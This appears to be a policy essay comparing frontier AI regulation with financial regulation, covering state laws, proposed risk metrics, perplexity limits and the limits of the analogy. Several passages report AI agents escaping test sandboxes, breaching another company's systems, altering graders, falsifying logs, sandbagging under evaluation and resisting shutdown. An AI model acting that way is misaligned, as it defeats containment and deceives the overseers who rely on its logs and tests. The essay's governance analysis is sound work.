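Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The main duties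 in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Developers know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Some banks are similarly trusted to calculate their own risk weights, but the output floor limits their discretion. SB 53 sets no such floor. A company that writes a vague framework has little to violate, so the report treats the required level of detail as one of the main choices California still has to make.

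California also comes closest to collecting information across companies. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and summaries of the developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and must publish an anonymized overview each year. New York has put its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

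The Illinois audits could provide the outside check that self-written frameworks lack, but much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them.

Congress may replace all of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a frontier developer's plan to write the three state laws into federal law and stop states from adding their own. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but if Congress later weakened it, there would be no state laws to fall back on.

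### Building visibility in advance

Regulators receive incident reports after something has gone wrong. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, an OECD working paper by Paech and Cohen, examines what they need to know before then. It finds six recurring problems in eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance: companies know more than their supervisors, authorities fail to recognize systemic risk, rules adapt slowly, late action leaves bad practices entrenched, rules do not achieve what they should, and countries fail to coordinate.

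In a summary of the paper, Paech puts visibility first, through reporting duties and disclosure standards that are in place before regulators need the data. For derivatives, such duties came only after the crisis. Paech also wants rules to depend on what an activity does, not on its legal form. Otherwise an AI company could avoid a rule about "releasing" a model by using the model to run its own services, much as shadow banks avoided the rules for banks.

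The paper also recommends writing emergency plans in advance. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank. This somewhat overstates how orderly the 2023 rescue was, since the authorities improvised much of it over a weekend. But the FDIC did have a routine for quickly taking over a failed bank, and nobody has a comparable one for an AI model that has escaped its developer's control.

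Coordination may be harder for AI than for finance. Bank supervisors broadly agree that they want stability, but governments disagree about privacy, free expression and competition in digital markets. Paech would make cooperation binding where countries' interests align and let countries attach conditions to market access where they don't. This needs money and skilled staff on a scale Paech compares to the reforms after 2008.

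Case studies from finance can show why reporting should start early, but not which facts about an AI model are worth reporting. Mehta's proposal is the most detailed attempt to specify them.

### A clearinghouse for warnings

Mehta concentrates on models that developers use internally. The first half of the proposal is a route from discovery to action:

1. A finder, such as a company's test team, an outside researcher or a government evaluator, sends a report in a standard format. It covers a dangerous capability, a sign that a model is escaping control, a security breach or a flaw in a model's alignment.
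2. A government clearinghouse ranks the report by severity and compares it with reports from other companies.
3. It passes the report to one of four working groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has a plan written in advance, for example to cut a model off from the network.

The comparison in step 2 makes the scheme macroprudential. The clearinghouse would raise an alarm if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more companies within a set period, or if several companies crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. It would also track what developers share, such as training data, cloud providers, test suites and outside contractors. All four of Anthropic's security incidents happened in tests built by one partner. A clearinghouse that knew the partner's other customers could have warned them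 after the first report.

In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive the reports and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, could assess them. Neither can force companies to report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. This is a serious early weakness, since the company with the most to hide has the least reason to join.

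### Safety buffers and how to measure them

Under the second half of Mehta's proposal, developers of riskier models would face more testing and tighter restrictions on how the models are used, just as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. Three measures would determine how tight the restrictions are.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

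ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely used model in the sector so far. Mehta's example is an internal research agent with training compute of 3 × 10²⁶, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the three values gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. However, the company has disclosed too little to settle autonomy and reach, which might be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Those values would give an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵. The clearinghouse would use this higher figure, which would put the model in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore get lighter treatment by disclosing more.

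Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

A team's hours are multiplied by its scores for independence and access, each of which is at most 1. Access is 1.0 for evaluators who can study the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with generous use of it and 0.2 for those who can only use it as a customer would. For example, 1,000 hours by a team with independence of 0.5 and access of 0.2 count as 100 hours, while 200 hours by fully independent experts with full access count as 200. In Mehta's example, three teams spent 1,680 hours on the research agent, but these count as only 588, short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. The company's own testers, whose independence is just 0.3, worked 1,200 of the 1,680 hours.

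The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. Mehta describes the score but gives no formula. The research agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it behaves well in short tests but less reliably in long ones. It therefore loses most of its outside network access and cannot be given new users or tools. It also loses access to the software pipeline until an independent audit.

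These weights and thresholds are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiment. Nobody has shown that a model with more counted hours causes less harm, or that two evaluators would give the same model the same autonomy score.

Another problem with CRTH is that it counts hours of testing regardless of what they find. Two hundred hours that uncover ten serious flaws count the same as two hundred that uncover none. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model may still be unsafe, and treats CRTH as a guide to uncertainty. The robustness score would have to detect the danger itself, and it is reliable only if models behave the same way in tests as they do in use.

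Mehta also expects companies to game the measures, as banks gamed risk weights. The suggested defences include standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's own score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reports.

### A surge index for AI

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, modelled on the credit-to-GDP gap, to decide when every developer should tighten its safeguards. The index mainly tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers has been rising. A rise from 10 × 10²⁵ to 15 × 10²⁵ in a quarter would count as 50 percent growth in that component. Two faster signals supplement it, the number of models that have crossed danger thresholds and the speed at which scores on standard tests of AI agents are improving. The authority would have to respond publicly to the index but could use its own judgement,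 much as European authorities do with the countercyclical buffer.

Unlike the credit gap, Mehta's index has no thresholds yet, and there is no history of AI crises from which to choose them.

ECAR can also understate growth across the whole sector, because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. Suppose four leading models each have autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, and over the next year all of them come to work twice as independently and reach twice as many users. If the models that set the scale have doubled too, the four still score 0.8 and 0.5, and the index's main component doesn't change unless training compute grows. The trend in Britain's credit gap caused a similar problem after 2008. The scores on agent tests would probably reflect part of the change, but a fixed scale would measure growth better.

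Mehta would relax the requirements when progress slows, partly because rules that can loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. That political argument is reasonable, but a slowdown does not make existing models less capable, and companies may keep giving them more work.

Some of the data for an index is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures, which would be much more useful if other companies reported theirs using the same definitions and somebody outside checked them.

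### Can one number limit capability?

OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model's predictions of the next fragment of text are. Developers pretrain a model to make these predictions before they train it to be an assistant. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better.

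Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The essay included OpenAI's own figures back to GPT-3.5. That model's loss was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Under his proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

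This is a form of evidence-triggered regulation. A limit based on a model's loss has an advantage over most safety tests, which need a finished model. Researchers can forecast loss before training ends, so the limit could stop a model before it is finished.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at one can't be compared with the same score at another. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability.

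Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the measure. Suppose the limit forbids a loss below 0.70 and a developer expects to reach 0.69. It could leave some code out of pretraining, finish at 0.72 and then teach the model to program through reinforcement learning. The model would comply and might be just as capable. Developers would be gaming the limit to make their models look weaker, whereas banks game risk weights to look safer. Kaplan thinks pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning could be more dangerous.

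An outside body could make the scores comparable by testing every pretrained model on the same secret text. This test would still miss what models learn after pretraining, so loss could be one indicator among several but not the only limit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), similarly calls loss a good candidate for one such metric. Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), reads OpenAI's "evolving limits" as no limits at all. That is too harsh on the idea, but a company that can revise its own limit is not very constrained by it, and the two OpenAI essays name no outside verifier.

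### Who could make a company stop?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
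- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or its training.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

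The power to block training goes far beyond FSOC's power to designate a firm. Amodei wants a clear administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic draft that would have allowed a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A regulator would have to forecast that harm before anyone had used the model, and the MetLife case shows how well a company's lawyers can attack such a forecast.

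VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days and has delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because one company that ignores them can endanger everyone.

The fifth principle is the most macroprudential and the least developed. Limiting the whole industry's pace requires an agreed measure of that pace, and the dispute over perplexity shows that even two companies that want one disagree about what to measure.

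Congress has passed none of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto such rules.

### Capture, coercion and false assurance

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so large developers can bear them more easily than start-ups. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion.

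The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as the state laws do with their $500 million thresholds. Mehta would also tie requirements to capability and offer free compliance tools. But Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt these exemptions spare them the burden. For example, a hospital might demand the same paperwork from a small AI supplier as from a large one. Exemptions also leave gaps. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

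Capture can also happen through hiring. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state agency that receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't suggest that the report was biased. Mehta wants officials to face a waiting period before they can join an AI company, and wants regulators to employ their own machine-learning experts. These remedies conflict, because a long waiting period would make government jobs less attractive to the experts regulators most need.

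Mehta also takes seriously the risk of abuse by the state itself. A clearinghouse that holds information on every company's most dangerous discoveries could help a government spy on developers, force them to build back doors or punish companies that fall out of favour. A voluntary system built under one administration could pass to a worse one. The proposed safeguards are legal limits on how officials may use the data, no collection of the models themselves, an oversight board, appeals to the courts, and an expiry date unless legislators renew the scheme.

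The expiry date could end an abusive scheme, but it could also end a useful one after a few quiet years, as Coffee warned about financial laws. Limits on the data seem safer because they reduce the harm officials could do and don't require a vote to keep the whole system.

The hardest objection to answer is that these ratios and tiers could look rigorous without measuring anything real. Mehta raises it, along with a list of places where the comparison with banking fails, and replies that the measures are meant to be tested and corrected in a pilot. The pilot would simulate events such as the theft of a model or a sudden jump in capability at several companies, and record how quickly people responded.

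That answer is good for a pilot but weaker once a law depends on the numbers, because errors may then go uncorrected for years, as they did in the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Whoever runs an AI scheme should at least have to publish how often its scores failed to predict problems that later came to light.

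## Where does the comparison between finance and AI break down?

Mehta, whose proposal borrows heavily from the Basel rules, also lists where the comparison with finance fails. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way an accountant audits a balance sheet. No market continuously reprices the risk that a developer poses. AI capability changes over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles last years. If safeguards fail, AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. It also matters that regulators have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, that models may react to being tested, and that governments want conflicting things from AI policy.

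People use the comparison to support several conclusions, and each difference between finance and AI weakens only some of them. For example, the lack of a common unit undermines the case for an AI version of the capital ratio, but not the case for incident reports.

### No lender of last resort

A central bank can stop a run because it can create the money that everyone wants. In the earlier example, a $24 million loan saved a sound bank from a $6 million loss. Because a panic depends on what people expect, the promise of help can itself do much to calm it, as it did for corporate bonds in March 2020.

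Nothing comparable exists for a harmful AI system that has spread. If people have copied a model's files to thousands of computers, no authority can issue anything that cancels the copies, and a reassuring announcement won't slow their spread. Mehta accepts that this makes safeguards put in place beforehand more important for AI than for banks.

It would be a mistake to accept the same level of risk from AI as from finance. Suppose banking rules allow a serious crisis about once every fifty years. A country might then have two in a century and recover from both, at great cost. If a permanent AI disaster had the same 2 percent chance each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be only 13 percent.

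Defenders of the comparison can answer that financial rescues are less complete than they look. Central banks can supply cash, but they cannot bring back the output that a crisis destroys. AI developers can also act in an emergency by cutting a model off from the network, changing its passwords and restoring damaged systems from backups.

OpenAI had to use such tools in 2026. Between May and July, agents in its cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated across supposedly separate runs. They also broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using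 and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI eventually stopped the activity, but the UN panel warns that this does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents.

### No common unit

A bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, so an examiner who knows two of these can work out the third. A bank's loan is its borrower's debt, so supervisors can check one set of books against the other. Because these amounts are all in dollars, an authority can add them up across the whole system, as the Fed did with the $3 trillion of AI commitments.

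A bank's debt also appears as an asset in its lender's books, but a dangerous capability has no matching record elsewhere. Nor does anybody know how to add up the misalignment of ten models. An AI score therefore cannot serve the purpose of a capital ratio, which shows how large a loss a bank can survive. Nobody could calculate a comparable margin for a model that scores 0.75 for robustness.

Better access helps less than one might hope. METR had extensive access to internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

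Perplexity, OpenAI's candidate for a shared measure, also misses much of the improvement in AI capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the best models gained 10 points a year, a limit on perplexity would still have allowed a gain of about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

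Mehta replies that banks' risk-weighted assets are estimates too, and regulators still find them useful. Even figures in dollars can mislead, as when Silicon Valley Bank's official capital left out $15.2 billion of losses. But loans eventually fall due, which shows whether the estimate was right. No set date tests an estimate of a model's misalignment, so an error can last until something goes wrong. Computing power is easier to check because using it produces invoices and electricity bills, but Mehta concedes that monitoring it would not make capability as easy to verify as capital.

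AI risk has no market price comparable to a bank's borrowing costs. A bank's lenders may charge it more within hours of getting worried, whereas investors in an AI company mostly price its future profits and would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. This difference matters less than it may seem, because market prices were also calm for most of the boom before 2008.

### Learning without a catastrophe

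Greenwood and colleagues could test their warning signals against 50 banking crises. There have been no AI catastrophes to test against, so nobody can calculate what share a warning signal would have caught.

Danielsson and Uthemann give a reason to think AI is at less of a disadvantage than this suggests. They argue that every financial crisis comes from the same three weaknesses: high leverage, a rush for safety when trouble starts, and a system so opaque that its members stop trusting each other. The details are new each time, and the authorities generally learn which data they needed only after the damage has begun. In 2008, they realized too late how much it mattered that banks had kept certain slices of the mortgage pools.

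If that is right, AI regulators can use the general diagnosis without waiting for an AI disaster. They can look for components that many systems share, services nobody can do without, and weaknesses that companies cannot see in one another.

Near misses can fill part of the gap. Airlines learn from incidents in which nobody dies, and the UN panel examined the OpenAI incident in a similar spirit. The panel noted that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for a shared clearinghouse. But people managed to stop the agents in the incidents on record, so these incidents can show how agents escape but are poor evidence of how often a much more capable agent would escape permanently. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

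### Months instead of years

Britain's credit gap took almost three years to climb from zero to the level that called for the full buffer, and banks would then have had up to a year's notice to raise the capital. METR estimates that the length of task an AI model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. In an earlier report, the UN panel said that the complexity of AI's tasks doubles every four to seven months, according to a July news report by Le Poidevin. Over a year, the fastest of these rates gives a roughly tenfold increase and the slowest a threefold increase, so an AI rule with a year's notice would take effect on models very different from the ones that prompted it.

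Paech points out that delay also has lasting effects. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI and exempted systems already in use when the new deadlines arrive. Companies therefore have longer to install systems that the rules may never cover.

Checking also takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team needs to review it. If a developer finishes a model every four months and each review takes six, after two years it has built six models and the reviewers have finished four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They accept that a review may reasonably take longer than training, but want developers to commit beforehand to what reviewers must finish before the next step. Even inside OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic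 in May and understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

At this speed, a council that waits for a trend, consults the industry and then tightens its rules will usually be too late. Two other tools from finance suit fast change better. One is an automatic trigger. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Under Mehta's scheme, a bad test result can likewise tighten controls at once. The other tool is a safeguard that is always in place, like Britain's 2 percent buffer. Bank runs move much faster than AI progress, and banks rely mostly on preparations made in quiet years to survive them.

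### When the thing under examination reacts

An AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas a mortgage is no less likely to default because an examiner has opened the file. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, describes two forms of this behaviour. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model may do badly on purpose to avoid scrutiny or retraining. In a test of its behaviour, it may appear more honest or cooperative than it would be in use. Both make the model look safer than it is. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents in the OpenAI incident went further by altering the program that graded them and falsifying logs of their own activity.

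Any AI stress test would depend on the inference that a system that passes is safe in use. That inference is weaker if the system can behave differently when it is being tested. People in finance also react to being watched. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Bear Stearns's sales before reporting dates and the banks' macro hedges are examples. But an examiner who distrusts a bank's managers can check the loan files, whereas with AI the misleading evidence may come from the system being examined. The closest equivalents of the loan files are the model's internals, its training data, and activity logs that it cannot edit.

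Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to describing the problem this way. In their view, the OpenAI incident was a failure of corporate oversight, and the UN panel sidelined "tried-and-tested corporate liability". That would bring AI closer to finance, because every escaped agent would be traceable to a company that failed to contain it. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees and names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

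Liability would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents better. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a developer worth $500 billion has no more financial reason to prevent $5 trillion of damage than $1 trillion. Assigning blame in court also does not make later tests more reliable.

### Supervisors who want different things

Bank supervisors share the aim of stability. Paech argues that governments have no such common aim in digital regulation, and the same is true of AI. For example, if a developer lets anyone download a model, smaller companies can compete more easily and researchers can study it, but nobody can take the model back. Two governments might agree on these facts and still want opposite rules. Meetings of an AI body built like the Basel Committee would therefore not be enough to produce agreement.

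However, stability is a vague aim. Danielsson and Uthemann say that authorities can define it only in very general terms, such as preventing the failure of important institutions, and that lobbying and politics change how they pursue it. FSOC's repeated rewriting of its guidance fits that description. A shared aim also does not guarantee action. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend.

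Paech suggests that governments bind themselves only where their interests align. If so, keeping AI systems under human control is a plausible subject for a first agreement, since no government gains from an agent that nobody can stop. The United States and the Soviet Union shared few aims in 1987, yet they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. Copies of a file are much harder to count than missiles, so an AI agreement would probably have to rely on inspecting chips and data centres.

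### Where AI is easier to oversee

Some differences favour AI regulators. There are few frontier developers, whereas the United States alone has thousands of banks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot exercise. But the exercise left out Chinese developers, and once a developer has published a model's files, other people can run and modify the model with no examiner present.

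Evaluators can also copy a model and run the same test many times, while nobody can rerun the events of September 2008. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour 79 percent of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 10 percent of the time. Developers can also search old transcripts, as Anthropic did with 481 million. Repetition helps much less if the model recognizes the test, because it could hide the same behaviour in every run.

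The third advantage is that pausing a model that is still in testing mainly delays its developer, whereas closing a large bank hurts borrowers and other firms even when the alarm was correct. AI regulators can therefore tolerate far more false alarms, which partly makes up for the lack of a reliable indicator.

The off switch works only while the system is contained, and using it becomes more disruptive as hospitals and companies come to depend on the model. It may not always work even in testing. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported in July that the UN panel had found cases of AI systems resisting attempts to shut them down. The panel also said there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions.

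### Which AI harms resemble a financial crisis?

Anthropic's August risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. That distinction, together with how much experience people have of each harm, gives a rough idea of where the comparison with finance holds:

| Harm | Can people undo it? | Past cases to learn from | Fit with finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at a shared AI supplier | Yes, usually within days | Many | Close |
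| Same flaw in many products | Mostly, with a fix or a different model | Many small ones | Good |
| Wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks | Partly; stolen data stays stolen | Some | Fair |
| Gradual dependence on AI | Slowly, if people keep the skills | Few | Loose |
| Misaligned agent that is still contained | Yes | Some | Good for monitoring, poor for testing |
| Permanent loss of control | No | None | Poor |

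An outage at an AI supplier resembles a liquidity crisis because the supplier's customers are sound but temporarily lack something they need, and the damage grows the longer they go without it. Backup plans and limits on relying on one supplier make sense here for the same reasons as in banking. A government could even act like a lender of last resort by keeping some computing capacity and a few older models in reserve, and lending them to hospitals and payment firms until the service came back.

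AI systems that share a flaw resemble the ten banks with the same mortgages, but developers can usually repair a flaw once they know about it, while a bank usually can't repair a bad loan.

Dependence on AI builds up gradually, like credit in a boom, but nobody has a measure of it as good as the ratio of debt to GDP. If a workforce lost its skills, no institution could quickly replace them the way a central bank can supply money in a financial crisis.

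The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If that became permanent, recovery would be impossible, so loss-absorbing buffers and recovery plans would be useless. The tools from financial regulation that could still help are those that work beforehand, such as early reporting, comparisons across companies, independent examiners with the power to halt a training run, and safeguards that do not depend on a forecast.

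A single incident can also move from one row of the table to another. The agents at OpenAI started in a test environment that was supposed to contain them and ended up inside another company's systems. In the first days of such an incident, responders may not know whether they face a fault they can repair or something they can't stop.

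## Should AI rules wait for a failure?

No one would want to wait for a permanent loss of control before writing rules to prevent it. But most AI harms can be repaired, and for those there is a serious case for writing rules only after a failure.

Rules written after a failure can address a fault that people have actually seen. The liquidity coverage ratio exists because firms like Bear Stearns lost their funding within days. Rules written earlier may aim at the wrong danger. In 2005 many economists expected the next crisis to start with a sudden fall in the dollar, because the United States was borrowing so much from abroad. When the crisis came, the dollar rose. AI has an example too. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT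 had appeared. (The early draft was still useful, because it gave them a law to add the rules to.)

A failure also creates political support. Rajan's 2005 warning changed no law, while Congress passed Dodd-Frank less than two years after Lehman failed.

### Laws written in a panic

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano thinks this political support is part of the problem. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) uses her as its main example of scholars who distrust laws made in a crisis.

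Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators have to be seen doing something before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that already existed. Her first example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. Little research supported its requirements for boards and auditors, which apparently made no difference to how well financial firms withstood the 2008 crisis. Dodd-Frank called for 400 final rules and 87 studies but did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and after a year regulators had missed 104 deadlines. Congress passed Dodd-Frank six months before its own commission of inquiry reported, which supports Romano's argument.

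Mistakes in such laws also last. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's auditing requirements.

Romano does not think experts working slowly do much better. The Basel Committee had more time and knowledge than Congress, but its rules encouraged banks around the world to invest heavily in the same mortgage assets. She argues that this happens because firms change their behaviour in response to a rule, which changes the risk in ways nobody can predict. She therefore wants financial laws to expire after five or six years unless renewed, and to leave room for small experiments. Romano and the ecologist Levin developed the idea further in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021).

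John Coffee expects the industry to capture any renewal vote. He also complained that Romano criticizes Congress for acting without evidence but offers none for her own remedy. She replied that 35 American states passed laws in the late 1970s under which agencies would expire unless renewed, and that studies of these laws are mostly favourable. She admits that the studies are few and mostly qualitative, and no major agency closed. This is weak evidence for applying the idea to banks, which would lobby much harder.

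Romano's criticism also counts against waiting for a failure before writing AI rules, because legislators would then almost certainly write them in a panic. In The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, she says she would prefer policymakers to wait until they have enough information, but by then the public may have lost interest. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the pattern of angry reform and slow erosion back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Writing rules in a calm period, with a date for review, would avoid both problems. Five years is too long to wait for the first review of AI rules, because at METR's current rate the length of task a model can complete would double more than 16 times in that period.

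### What the 2008 crisis cost

One argument against waiting for a failure is how much the 2008 crisis cost, though the figure depends heavily on what economists count. Deborah Lucas, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2019 that the American bailouts cost taxpayers about $500 billion, including the value of the risks the government took on through its loans and guarantees.

Lost output was far larger. In 2013 Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the United States lost $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or 40 to 90 percent of a year's output, compared with what it would have produced if output had kept growing at its earlier trend. A 2018 study from the San Francisco Fed used a statistical model to separate the effect of the financial shock from other causes of the slump, and estimated the loss at about $70,000 in lifetime income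 for every American. In 2010 Andrew Haldane estimated the worldwide loss at $60 trillion to $200 trillion, depending on how much of the lost output was permanent.

That last assumption matters more than any other. Suppose an economy of $15 trillion falls 7 percent below its trend, a loss of $1.05 trillion in the first year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the present value of the total loss is about $4.8 trillion if the gap closes steadily over ten years and $21 trillion if it never closes.

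These figures probably overstate the damage somewhat, because the boom had inflated the trend. They also exceed the cost of waiting, since earlier rules would have prevented only part of the crisis. But if earlier rules had prevented just a tenth of the loss in the lowest Dallas estimate, they would have saved $600 billion. That is about nine times what the Financial Stability Board estimates its main reforms for large banks cost all its member economies combined each year.

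### A warning in 1998

Ten years before the 2008 crisis, finance had a smaller failure to learn from, that of the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and the rich. LTCM, whose partners included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, bet that small gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close, and it borrowed heavily to make those bets worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of about 27.

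Russia defaulted that August, investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. By late September LTCM had lost almost 90 percent of its capital. The New York Fed feared that a sudden sale of the fund's positions would hurt its lenders and freeze markets, so it brought the lenders together, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion. The rescue used no public money. Bear Stearns, which processed the fund's trades, refused to contribute.

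Much of what went wrong in 2008 was already visible in LTCM's case, including very high leverage, similar bets at many firms and lenders who could not see a borrower's total positions. In 1999, a government working group recommended that hedge funds disclose more and noted that the largest investment banks had about as much leverage as LTCM. Congress did not pass the disclosure rules. Weeks after the rescue, it had temporarily stopped one regulator from writing new rules for derivatives traded outside exchanges, and in 2000 it exempted most of these derivatives, including swaps like AIG's, from regulation.

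After LTCM, lenders became more careful with hedge funds, and markets coped when a fund called Amaranth lost about $6 billion in 2006. The reaction to LTCM fixed the fault in hedge funds, where people had seen it, but the same fault grew in investment banks and off-balance-sheet vehicles.

### When does waiting work?

Waiting is a good plan only if small failures come before large ones, somebody notices them, and people draw the right lesson in time. If any of these conditions isn't met, the large failure happens anyway, and the outcome then depends on whether people can repair the damage.

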